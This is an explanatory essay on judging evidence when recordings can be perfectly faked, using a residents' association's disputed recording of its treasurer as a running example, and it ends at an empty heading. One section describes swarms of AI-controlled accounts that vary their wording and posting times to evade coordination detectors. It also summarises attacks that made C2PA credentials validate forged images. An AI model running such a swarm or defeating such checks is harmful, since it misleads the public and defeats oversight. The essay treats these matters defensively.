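The association could use commitments for building contracts. Each contractor publishes the hash of his bid before the deadline and reveals the bid afterwards. A corrupt treasurer cannot leak a rival's price to her friend, because she doesn't know it, and she cannot alter a bid once it is in. (Bidders should add some random characters before hashing, or a rival could find the price by trying every likely figure.)

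A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a given date. To show that it was made after a given date, the file has to include something nobody could have known before then. Apple does both by having the phone collect a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and another after the photograph. The photograph must have been taken between the two.

People can mislead others with valid commitments by choosing which ones to reveal. For example, someone could appear to have foreseen which of eight candidates would win by committing to eight different predictions and revealing only the right one. The hash and date would check out, but the listener wouldn't see the seven wrong predictions. A group that relies on commitments should therefore keep a register of how many each person has made and require people to open all of them.

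### Challenges and call-backs

Suppose a man phones the association, says he is the roofing contractor's bookkeeper, and asks it to pay future invoices into a new account. If he can make perfect fakes, his familiar voice doesn't prove who he is, and neither would seeing him turn his head on camera.

A better challenge tests what the caller knows, with questions he could not predict. The member who takes the call picks five details at random from the job file. Suppose the real bookkeeper would get each one right 95% of the time, and an impostor who had studied the firm would manage 60%. The bookkeeper then answers all five correctly 77% of the time and the impostor 8% of the time, so a perfect score is about ten times as likely from the bookkeeper. If the member always asked the same five questions, the impostor could prepare, and a perfect score would be almost no evidence of who was calling.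 An impostor facing random questions has to steal the file or recruit somebody who knows the job.

The member could also hang up and ring the number printed in last year's contract. The impostor would then have to take over that line or bribe whoever answers it. The number has to come from a source that predates the request, because an impostor would supply a number he controls.

Writing about the Hong Kong fraud, Ferrara observes that one convincing meeting can defeat a firm's normal controls when staff treat a familiar face and voice as verification. If the employee had called one of the supposed colleagues on a number from the staff directory, faking the meeting would not have been enough. But a call-back confirms only who made the request, so it would not have caught a dishonest colleague.

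### Records of custody

A custody record lists everyone who has held an item, when they received it and what they did with it. A forger has to bribe a holder or introduce the fake before the record begins.

Each extra person who holds a record is another person the manipulator could bribe. If each holder has a 2% chance of being corrupt, a record with five holders has about a 10% chance of including at least one who is. If the first holder publishes a timestamped hash of the file on the day she receives it, none of the other four can swap in a different version unnoticed, and the risk of a swap falls to about 2%, the chance that she is corrupt herself.

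### Content Credentials in late 2026

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has made the most ambitious attempt to combine signatures, dates and custody in one record. Its Content Credentials are signed lists of claims about where a file came from, who edited it and whether AI was involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these credentials are optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them.

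Few published pictures carry C2PA credentials, although C2PA (2026) says that thousands of companies and organisations implement or contribute to the standard, and it announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. The press standards body IPTC regularly samples images from news sites around the world. Its *C2PA content credentials* shows that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had credentials in July 2026, and four of those 15 were on IPTC's own site. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of them a camera maker. At that rate, the absence of a credential is almost no evidence that a picture is fake.

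Platforms often fail to use the information they receive. In an audit that IPTC dates to March 2026, the online publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

If a picture loses its credential, a hidden watermark can point to a stored copy. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, recommend combining watermarks and credentials this way, but would show the public a result only when the stored hash matches the file exactly. Watermarks and credentials can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an image can carry both a valid credential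 asserting human authorship and an AI watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a conflict as a concrete reason to investigate.

Accurate labels can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe someone who takes a real photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI tool and circulates the result. The credential correctly records that AI altered the picture, so viewers dismiss a real event as synthetic.

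Most of the law concerns labels on AI output. Young and colleagues reported in January 2026 that South Korea requires AI companies to disclose generated material from that month, and that the European Union requires them to add machine-readable marks from August. California requires hidden marks from August 2026. It will also require large platforms to display provenance data from January 2027, and will require makers of new cameras and sound recorders sold in the state to offer users a provenance option from 2028.

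These laws will help with honest users and careless forgers. A determined manipulator can use open-source software that adds no marks, and Young and colleagues say California's legal standard, that marks be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, is not technically feasible. Provenance rules may also deter genuine witnesses. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker wants to leak footage anonymously, but her editing software has her name and email address on file. Apple tries to avoid this danger by putting the same company signature on every picture, so that outsiders cannot link photographs taken on the same phone.

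Independent tests of Content Credentials have gone badly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) altered the date on one signed image and the location on another, and approved checking tools displayed the false details without a warning. They also examined an AI image that someone had got a Nikon camera to sign. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but more than six months later one approved tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

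Genuine files can also fail verification. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certifies products without any technical review. They advise not yet relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence, though C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026.

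In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that passes verification as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently gives. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026), he argues that nobody can realistically repair the weakness in existing phones. A valid credential therefore rules out forgers who lack the skill or patience to get round it, but is little evidence against a forger who has both.

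### Making a challenger be specific

Because no record is beyond forgery, a guilty person can always claim that somebody might have tampered with it. Condrey proposes judging records by how specific that claim has to be. A challenger can dispute a good record only with an allegation that names a mechanism, gives a limited period, implies how much access the culprit needed and can be tested independently. For example, the challenger would have to allege that someone with administrator access set a particular computer's clock back between 14:00 and 14:47, rather than just say that the document could have been backdated. Investigators could then look for traces of the clock change.

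Condrey's own system records typing and inserts delays of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, which it calculates from a secret key and the current state of the document. In his tests it accepted all 1,000 genuine records and rejected all 30,000 forged ones. He concedes that a person who types out AI-written text gets a valid record, and that an attacker who already controls the core of the operating system can defeat it. But anyone who disputes a record has to allege one of these or something similar.

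The method is strongest when a forger would have to defeat several safeguards that don't depend on each other. Suppose he is certain to try, and has a 5% chance of beating a device's signature and a 5% chance of beating its timestamp. If the two are independent, he beats both 0.25% of the time, and the likelihood ratio can be at most 1/m, or 400. If one stolen password lets him forge both, he succeeds 5% of the time and the limit falls to 20. Condrey counts two safeguards as independent only if no single party controls both, they share no secret and no weakness, and breaking one doesn't help break the other.

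The proposal can be unfair to an innocent person. Someone whose key a skilled thief has copied may know only that she didn't sign the document. The evidence she needs to allege anything more specific may be in logs that her accuser controls. Before applying the criterion, a group should give her those logs and the help of someone who can read them. It should also apply the criterion only to records that have real safeguards, because "anyone could have made this" is a reasonable answer to a file with no history.

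### What the members can still do

The treasurer's recording is such a file. It has no device signature and no record of who held it before it reached the members, and they cannot call its anonymous sender back on a known number. The members can still use some of the methods, but others had to be in place before the alleged conversation.

| Method | Still possible after the recording arrives | Needed beforehand |
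|---|---|---|
| Signature | Ask the sender for the original file and device | A recorder that signs its files |
| Timestamp | Timestamp the copy received, to prevent later swaps | Timestamped bids, minutes and diaries |
| Challenge | Question the sender, treasurer and contractor | Nothing, though good job files help |
| Call-back | Ring the contractor to confirm any message in his name | A list of trusted numbers |
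| Custody | Log every holder from now on | A log starting with whoever made the recording |

Challenges are the most useful of these after the event. The committee can ask the sender questions about the meeting whose answers it can check, such as which job the contractor had come from that morning. A forger who invented the meeting has to guess. Silence would be weaker evidence of forgery than a wrong answer, since a real whistle-blower might fear that answering would identify him.

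Commitments can also help if the committee acts before the parties hear each other's accounts. It can ask the treasurer and the contractor for sealed statements of where they were on 3 March, and publish the hashes. Neither can then change their story to fit what the other says or what the sender reveals next. If they are guilty, they may already have agreed on a story, but without knowing what the committee would ask.

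The association can't obtain an earlier timestamp or a device signature now, and Condrey says his typing records can't be obtained afterwards either. For next year, the association could require officers to discuss contracts only in meetings recorded by a device that signs its recordings. The rule would not catch a corrupt treasurer, who would ask for her bribe somewhere else. It would mainly protect an honest one, because a forger would need the recorder's key as well as her voice to alter what she said in an official meeting. If that reduced the chance of forgery from 50% to 5%, the ratio for a recording of such a meeting would rise from 1.8 to 13.6 on the earlier figures. The rule would not make a clip of a private conversation in a car park any harder to forge.

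## Cross-checking through other people

The members can't authenticate the recording, but they can ask other people what they know. Suppose the hall's caretaker, the contractor's former bookkeeper and a timber merchant all say that the treasurer took a bribe. If the manipulator has a 0.2 chance of corrupting each of them, and corrupting one doesn't help him with the others, the chance that he has corrupted all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If there is also a 0.1 chance that he controls all three at once, perhaps because he holds their debts, the chance that all three are corrupt rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107, which is about 13 times as high.

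Finding more witnesses would barely help. With ten, the figure is still 0.1, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that one person controls everybody. Choosing more independent witnesses would help more. If the members could halve the chance of common control by choosing witnesses with no common employer or creditor, the figure for three witnesses would fall to about 0.058.

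### Witnesses who agree too well

Sources can share a fault without anyone intending it. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) describes a presumed serial killer whose DNA turned up at 40 crime scenes in Germany, Austria and France over fifteen years. The DNA belonged to a woman who worked in the factory that made the police's cotton swabs.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate how a small chance of a shared fault affects eyewitness evidence. They draw on experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect out of a line-up 52% of the time, and estimate that witnesses pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness at a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking him, guilty or not. Starting from even odds,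 three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Each further witness who agrees lowers it, so it never reaches 95%.

Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Ten honest witnesses would all pick out a guilty man in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, so perfect agreement begins to suggest bias. Gunn and colleagues think there is good sense in a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if all the judges had condemned him. A capital court had 23 judges, and in the line-up model a unanimous identification by 23 witnesses is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

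The members should therefore be reassured if the caretaker and the bookkeeper disagree about minor details, and curious if they use the same phrases. But a manipulator who anticipates this will script a few discrepancies, so the members should also find out how each witness learned what he claims. Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing the chains of testimony, inference and certification behind public claims. If the caretaker heard about the bribe from the bookkeeper, and the merchant has only heard the recording, then the bookkeeper is the association's only witness.

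### Faked crowds

A manipulator who can invent witnesses may not need to corrupt real ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, adapt to replies and need little human supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from fake accounts that only repost messages on a schedule, and from fake personas that people largely direct.

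Software for detecting coordinated campaigns usually looks for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. A swarm can vary its slang and posting times to avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently. Suppose 40 accounts on the association's online forum say they have heard rumours about the treasurer. If one person could run 40 accounts as easily as one, the 40 posts provide about as much evidence as a single post.

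There is less evidence that such campaigns change minds. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI can overcome the limits of operations run by people, but they say only that the harms may happen under certain conditions.

Exposing a fake crowd can also help the manipulator. Once people learn that many accounts are false, they may dismiss real critics as bots, or listen only to celebrities and officials. An association can avoid much of this because it has a membership roll and can count only the opinions of people somebody has met. A large platform has no such roll. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, which doesn't require judging whether each claim is true. They expect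 this to make attacks more expensive and riskier, but not to stop them, since attackers will train swarms to imitate real grassroots campaigns.

### Reaching agreement when some people lie

Even real people whom everyone knows can lie about what they have heard. Suppose the contractor phones each committee member separately, and they later disagree about whether he confessed. He may have told them different things, or one of them may be lying about the call. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when the honest members of a group can agree on one version. They used a story about an army to describe a problem in designing reliable computer systems, where a faulty part may send conflicting information to the others.

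A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat. Any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The generals can talk only in pairs.

With three generals, a single traitor can prevent this. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey whatever order the commander gives him directly. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

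A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports (his own and the other loyal lieutenant's) and one false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same result. In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so a committee needs at least ten members to tolerate three liars.

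If the generals can sign their messages, these limits disappear. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, his signatures expose him. The loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

Both solutions assume that every message arrives and that the recipient can tell who sent it. Perfect fakes undermine the second assumption on the telephone, so the committee would need call-backs or signatures before relying even on the four-person method. Asking the contractor to speak to everyone in the same room would be simpler, because he couldn't give different people different answers.

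The committee's honest members can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same value. Likewise, if the contractor lies to the whole committee, its honest members will all end up with the same lie. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate devices for any important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. For the committee, that means finding other sources who know about the payment.

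### Evidence that runs out

Those other sources may not care about the truth. The economist Bruno Strulovici asks whether a society can learn anything from intermediaries whose rewards may depend on what they and others report, but who have no direct interest in whether the reports are true, such as a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He finds that this depends on whether new evidence can be produced or the evidence runs out as investigators handle it. He calls the second case information attrition.

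Suppose an athlete gives two blood samples. One laboratory tests the first and finds a banned drug, and then a second laboratory tests the other. The second laboratory has the only evidence left, so nobody can contradict it. If it gains from condemning or clearing the athlete, it can report whatever benefits it, and if it gains from neither, it has no reason to spend money on the test. The first laboratory can foresee that the second one's report won't reflect the blood, so lying is no riskier for it than telling the truth, and the public learns nothing from either report.

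In Strulovici's general model, investigators arrive one after another. Each decides whether to pay for a search, may find a piece of evidence, and then publishes any report he likes. A planner can reward or punish each investigator, within fixed limits, based on all the reports that anyone ever makes. Strulovici proves that if the number of pieces of evidence has any upper limit, even 1,000, no system of rewards will get any investigator to search. An investigator would search only if a later one might contradict him, and eventually too little evidence remains for that to be likely. Earlier investigators foresee this, so they have no incentive to search either, all the way back to the first. Strulovici obtains a similar result when some participants are witnesses who learn what they know for free, provided that each discovery makes it more likely that nothing remains to be found.

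The result reverses when evidence never runs out. The planner can then reward investigators when later findings support their reports and punish them when later findings contradict them, with larger sums for more surprising reports. If the rewards are large enough, selfish investigators will keep searching until the public is as sure as the planner wants. The public can also learn when evidence might run out, as long as the chance that another piece remains never falls below some fixed level above zero.

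This helps much of science, because physicists can measure the electron's mass as often as they like, and a mathematical proof remains available however many people check it. Psychology experiments are more vulnerable, because someone who has taken part in one is no longer a fresh subject for it. Criminal investigations are more vulnerable still, because a crime scene contains a limited number of traces, testing can use them up, and culprits can destroy documents or intimidate witnesses.

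History may be the hardest case, because witnesses die as well. Strulovici's example is the February 1933 fire at the Reichstag, the German parliament building, which the Nazis blamed on communists and used to seize emergency powers. A court convicted Marinus van der Lubbe, and the regime beheaded him in 1934. After the war, the historian Fritz Tobias persuaded most of his colleagues that van der Lubbe had acted alone. In 2019 a German news organisation published a 1955 affidavit, found in Tobias's files, in which a former stormtrooper said that he and others had driven van der Lubbe to the building when it was already burning. Most of the stormtroopers allegedly involved had died in a Nazi purge, and the physical traces were long gone. Strulovici concludes that the strongest case for Nazi involvement seems to rest on one man's statement.

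People can replay a video without using it up, but Strulovici notes that if someone has fabricated it, any number of viewings are only as reliable as its source. The members in the treasurer example have the same problem, because even if they hired ten audio analysts, all ten would be listening to the same file.

The committee would do better to begin with questions that someone else can investigate again. Any surveyor can climb up and see whether the contractor used the materials he charged for. If the committee tells the first surveyor that a second will follow, and makes part of the fee depend on whether their findings match, the first has a reason to look carefully. But whoever examines the contractor's phone first could wipe it, so both sides should be present when someone copies it.

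Strulovici's pessimistic result holds only if four conditions are met together: the intermediaries don't care about the truth, the evidence runs out, nothing will ever reveal the truth publicly, and the investigators work in sequence. He doesn't claim that learning usually fails in practice, and he considers several ways to prevent the failure.

Investigators could work at the same time, without consulting each other, and earn a reward if their reports match. But they could also earn the reward by agreeing on a story beforehand, and whoever collects the reports might help them do so.

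The association could instead appoint people to watch the investigators, but bribery makes this expensive. Suppose a corrupt treasurer faces a £1,000 fine. An auditor who catches her must earn more than £1,000 for reporting it, or she could pay him to keep quiet and both would gain. The penalty for a false accusation must then exceed the auditor's reward, or he would accuse innocent people. Whoever checks the auditor must earn more than that penalty, and the sums grow without limit as more checkers are added.

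The most promising solution is to include somebody who cares about the truth. If the first laboratory believes the second is honest, it has a reason to be honest too, because the second might contradict it. The first laboratory doesn't have to be certain, provided the penalty for lying is large enough. Suppose an analyst would gain £500 by lying, and only an honest successor would expose him. If he is sure the next analyst is honest, a penalty just above £500 deters him. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance, the penalty must exceed £5,000. The association should therefore give the last check on any irreplaceable evidence to someone whom both the members and the other investigators believe to be honest.

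This also explains why distrust is harmful. Someone who thinks all intermediaries are selfish can reasonably ignore their reports about evidence that runs out, so two such people who start with different opinions may stay divided no matter how many reports appear. Once investigators expect their successors to lie, even a selfish investigator who might have told the truth has less reason to do so.

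### Misleading people with real results

Replicable research doesn't protect people who see only some of it. In 1954, the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies the industry's tactics and simulates the effects of such filtered evidence.

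Their simulated scientists choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. Scientists who favour the new treatment test it, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers do no research, start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists come to agree that the new treatment is better while the policy makers become almost certain that it is worse.

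Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients. By chance, 26% of such trials will have fewer than five successes, so in an average round the propagandist has about five misleading results to pass on. A policy maker's beliefs will then move toward the truth on average only if she hears directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists. With 100 patients in each trial, only 13% of trials are misleading, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand are.

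Adding scientists can make things worse when policy makers have time to listen to only a few, because the extra research mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. He can also fund his own research. With money for 1,000 patients, he does best to run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment fails.

A well-meaning journalist can do some of the same damage. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved toward the truth, but never faster, and often much more slowly, than when the journalist picked two results at random.

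The policy makers in the model treat the propagandist's results as though nobody had selected them, which makes them less rational than they first appear. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that correcting for the selection might protect against the propagandist, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can permanently polarise a community.

People select real research this way. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the dangers of misrepresenting scientific evidence online* describes an analysis of 5 million tweets about masks. In those tweets, science journalists and conspiracy theorists both promoted some studies and disparaged others, building two opposing bodies of evidence. It is less clear how much this changes beliefs. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* cites experiments in which an apparent lack of consensus among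 scientists made people only slightly less likely to believe a finding.

The treasurer's rival could use the same method by asking 20 builders whether she overpaid for the roof and circulating only the answers from those who think she did. The members would be safer with one thorough valuation than with 20 quick opinions, but if they do ask 20 builders, they should publish all the answers together. For science, Weatherall and colleagues similarly recommend funding a few large studies or having scientists combine small ones before publishing.

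### Telling the truth and checking claims

In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) used a simulation of 900 agents to test whether a group can outweigh a manipulator's influence by adding honest members. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest but never check anything, and investigators are honest and check what others tell them, at some loss to themselves. Agents tend to copy whichever neighbours are doing better.

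At the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 against a truth-teller and loses 0.15 against an investigator. A truth-teller gains 0.25 relative to an investigator, because checking lowers only the investigator's payoff. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, and the population cycles among them. Song and colleagues then fixed some agents as permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators and averaged 20 runs for each setting. The table shows where each kind of fixed agent had its greatest effect. For the network with a few well-connected hubs, it shows the greatest effect at low numbers of fixed agents.

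| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the other agents | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers among the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| A few well-connected hubs | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Permanent truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. Permanent investigators made deception unprofitable, so more of the other agents became truthful. Beyond a certain point, adding more of either kind of agent weakened its effect.

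Song and colleagues call the fixed agents AI, but these agents have no special abilities, so nothing in the simulation depends on the label. The more important limitation is that investigators always detect deception. If fakes are perfect, the finding applies only to investigators who check things the forger can't control. In the simulation's payoffs, truth-tellers benefit from investigators without sharing their expenses, which suggests that volunteers who do an association's checking may give up. The association could instead pay an auditor out of subscriptions.

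### Counterfeit signs of trustworthiness

Nobody can check everything, so people look for signs that someone else deserves their trust. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) draws on research which finds that people look for ability, goodwill toward them and moral integrity. Porter argues that manipulators can fake all three well enough to fool people who reason competently.

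A manipulator can make himself seem competent by inviting his audience to check a claim he has chosen. The American broadcaster Alex Jones said that the government had bombed its own troops with weapons that turn people gay, and told new listeners to search for the story. They would have found reputable outlets reporting that the Pentagon had once tried to develop such a weapon. Those reports don't support his claim, but they make him look well informed. The Flat Earth Society's forum teaches readers a calculation that supposedly shows nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the Earth were round, and then shows them such a photograph. Readers can check the arithmetic and even take the photograph themselves without noticing the mistake in the calculation's assumptions.

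The other signs are easier to fake. A manipulator can flatter his audience by telling them that only they are clever enough to see the truth, say that he is protecting them, and tell moving stories about sacrifices he has made for his principles.

Porter argues that fact-checking is likely to fail once people trust a manipulator, because a fact-checker who contradicts a trusted source looks unreliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a member who is undecided about the treasurer hears from a popular colleague, whom he expects to be right 90% of the time, that she is guilty. A fact-checker whom he expects to be right 60% of the time then says that she is innocent. The member should still put the chance of guilt at 86%. It would take six such fact-checkers, all independent, to bring it below 50%. But if he learned that the colleague was right only 50% of the time, one fact-checker would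 bring it to 40%.

Porter therefore recommends undermining trust in the manipulator, preferably by showing that he lacks goodwill or integrity, because his audience may have adopted too much of his worldview to doubt his ability. The evidence for this approach is limited. Porter acknowledges that fact-checking sometimes works and that undermining trust will be very difficult, and even success would only free people to look for better sources.

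The method can also be used against honest people. A manipulator who can make perfect fakes could discredit the association's auditor with a recording of her mocking the members. Before withdrawing their trust from anyone, the members should ask for evidence that the manipulator would struggle to forge, such as an entry in the official company register showing that the popular colleague part-owns a rival roofing firm.

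## Holding a hearing on disputed evidence

After the committee has collected ledgers, surveys and witnesses, somebody has to weigh them, with the treasurer present and able to answer. Courts have done this for longer than any other institution, and people could falsify almost everything that courts hear. Diamantis and colleagues conclude from the history of trials that judges and juries will cope with deepfakes, even perfect ones, as they coped with lying witnesses and doctored photographs, by hearing more evidence about each disputed item.

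Diamantis and colleagues expect undetectable fakes because forgers learn from each new detector. The generators they describe contain a detector, and each fake it catches helps improve the next. Also, if a fake differs from a genuine recording only in that the event never happened, a court can't authenticate the recording without first proving the event the recording was meant to prove.

### How courts came to hear liars

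In the eleventh century, a man accused of stealing a horse might have to carry a red-hot iron for nine paces. The court bandaged his hands, inspected them three days later, and took infected burns as proof that he had lied about his innocence. People believed that God decided the result, so nobody in court had to choose between two sworn accounts. After the Church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, jurors had to make that choice themselves.

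For centuries afterwards, jurors rarely had to decide which witnesses to believe. Judges preferred sealed documents to spoken testimony, and they refused to hear the people they thought most likely to lie, including the parties to a lawsuit, their spouses, anyone with money at stake, convicted criminals and atheists. Legal treatises suggested that jurors who still faced conflicting oaths should lean towards the side with more witnesses, a rule that anyone able to fabricate witnesses could exploit. From the 1840s, legislators in Britain and America removed the bans on testimony one by one.

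Jurors have no special skill at spotting liars. In the experiments that Diamantis and colleagues cite, people correctly told truth from lies about 54% of the time, professionals did little better, and attending to a speaker's manner may have made people worse at it. A skilled liar's testimony is therefore much like a perfect fake, because studying it alone reveals almost nothing. Jurors can still learn something because the opposing lawyers show them whether the witness's story is consistent with itself and with everything else they know. The main tool for this is cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness and follows up on answers that the witness had no chance to prepare.

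This history shows that courts kept working, but not that their verdicts were right. The article supports its claim about the power of cross-examination mainly with tributes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore and the US Supreme Court. Such tributes are weaker evidence than a measurement of how often juries reach the correct answer with and without cross-examination.

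### Photographs as witnesses

Some judges at first trusted photographs completely, even though people had known for decades that they could be faked. In the 1860s, William Mumler sold portraits in which the sitter's dead relatives seemed to float overhead, and experienced photographers who watched him work couldn't find the trick. Yet in 1882, the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a dead man's cut throat, reasoning that no witness could be more impartial than the sun.

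New York's highest court had taken a more careful view in 1881, when it compared a photograph to a painted portrait. A witness who had seen the scene could testify that the picture was a good likeness, and the picture then illustrated what she said. Lawyers call this pictorial testimony. Courts later accepted a second method for pictures that no witness can confirm, such as footage of a bank robbery during which the staff were locked in the vault. Under this "silent witness" approach, someone explains how the camera works, who removed the film and why the result is reliable.

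Both methods link the picture to a person whom the other side can question. Diamantis and colleagues admit that neither works perfectly. Jurors don't treat a vivid photograph as just an illustration, and lawyers often fail to ask whether anyone later altered a recording.

Their best example of the approach working is a car crash. A woman filming her dog's trick accidentally records a collision in the background, and the video shows that one driver had a green light. She testifies that she was watching the dog and missed the collision, and that she used her phone's ordinary settings. She also brings the phone, which still holds the file. Anyone could have generated such a video from a sentence of text, but she had no reason to, because she has no stake in the dispute. The chance that somebody would have forged the video is tiny, so the mere possibility of forgery is a poor reason to reject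 it.

The recording of the treasurer has none of these advantages. Only she and the contractor could say whether it matches a real conversation, and neither is likely to vouch for it. The sender is anonymous, so nobody can explain which device made it or who has handled it since. Jurors could once have compared the voice with hers, but a perfect fake would pass that test. The association isn't bound by courtroom rules, so it may still listen to the recording, but should give it much less weight than the dog owner's video.

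### What keeps witnesses honest

If recordings depend on witnesses to vouch for them, we need to know what keeps the witnesses honest. Regina Rini argues that recordings themselves help by acting as a backstop, since people take more care when a recording might contradict them. Rini fears that this backstop will fail once everyone distrusts recordings, and that within a few years we may have little reason to believe strangers at all.

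Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks this gets the order wrong. On his account, photographers' norms against manipulation made recordings trustworthy in the first place, and people can repair such norms. He suggests removing the profit from deepfakes, closing the forums that share them and taking down popular tools for making them. Diamantis and colleagues doubt that this would help a court, because rules against fakes nobody can identify are hard to enforce and most litigants aren't professional photographers with a reputation to protect. Litigants may also gain a great deal from one good forgery.

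Diamantis and colleagues then reverse Rini's argument. Testimony is much older than recording, so it can support recordings. A video deserves belief when a credible person can say where it came from. This is a good answer to the fear that testimony will collapse, but it doesn't fully answer the more modest worry that witnesses will lie more often than they did when everyone believed cameras. Courts managed for centuries without recordings, but for much of that time they refused to hear the witnesses with the strongest motives to lie.

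However, the backstop in Rini's argument can be any record the witness can't alter, not just a recording. A witness will be careful if he fears that a phone company's call log, a bank's ledger or last year's timestamped minutes could contradict him, so an association that keeps good records also gets more honest testimony.

### The treasurer's hearing

Suppose the committee appoints a panel of three members with no stake in the election. A member named Ellis brings the charge and offers the recording as evidence. He can testify only that it arrived in his inbox, as it did in everyone else's. The panel should still ask whether he knew it was coming, whether he has any idea who sent it, and whom he supports for treasurer.

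The panel should next ask how anyone could have obtained the recording. If the conversation took place by phone, the phone company will have a record of the call. If it took place in the hall, then the contractor or someone else present recorded it, or someone hid a device there. Ellis doesn't have to know which of these happened, but each possibility gives the panel something to check. If the panel rules out all of them, it has strong reason to doubt the recording, however convincing it sounds.

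The panel also has to consider who gains. The treasurer can name the people who would like her job, and question them if they testify. Ellis can reply that nobody gains more from a finding of forgery than the treasurer does. Neither point is decisive, but together they help the panel estimate how likely forgery is, which limits how much weight the recording can have.

The most useful part of the hearing is the search for other evidence that should exist if the recording is genuine. A contractor pays a bribe to get something, so the panel examines how he won the work. Suppose there is an even chance that someone would have forged the recording. On the earlier figures, the recording raises the panel's belief that the treasurer is corrupt from 20% to 31%. The panel then finds in the file that she overruled a surveyor who had ranked another roofer first. If a corrupt treasurer would do that 60%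 of the time and an honest one 15% of the time, the decision is four times as likely if she is corrupt, and the panel's belief rises to 64%.

Ellis asks her about it. She answers that the other roofer had no insurance and that his insurer had confirmed this in a letter. The panel looks up the insurer's number itself and calls, and the insurer confirms what she said. Suppose an honest treasurer who had overruled the surveyor would have a 75% chance of being able to give a reason that checks out, and a corrupt one a 15% chance. The panel's belief then falls to 26%.

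If the panel had stopped when Ellis finished presenting the file, it would have thought her guilty. The two facts about the contract changed its view much more than the recording did, and the panel could assess both facts without deciding whether the recording was real.

The panel should question the treasurer and the contractor separately about the job before either sees the file, because a witness who has read the documents can fit a story to them. The panel should question Ellis's witnesses just as closely, since a manipulator may have bribed one of them.

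### The burden of proof and the liar's dividend

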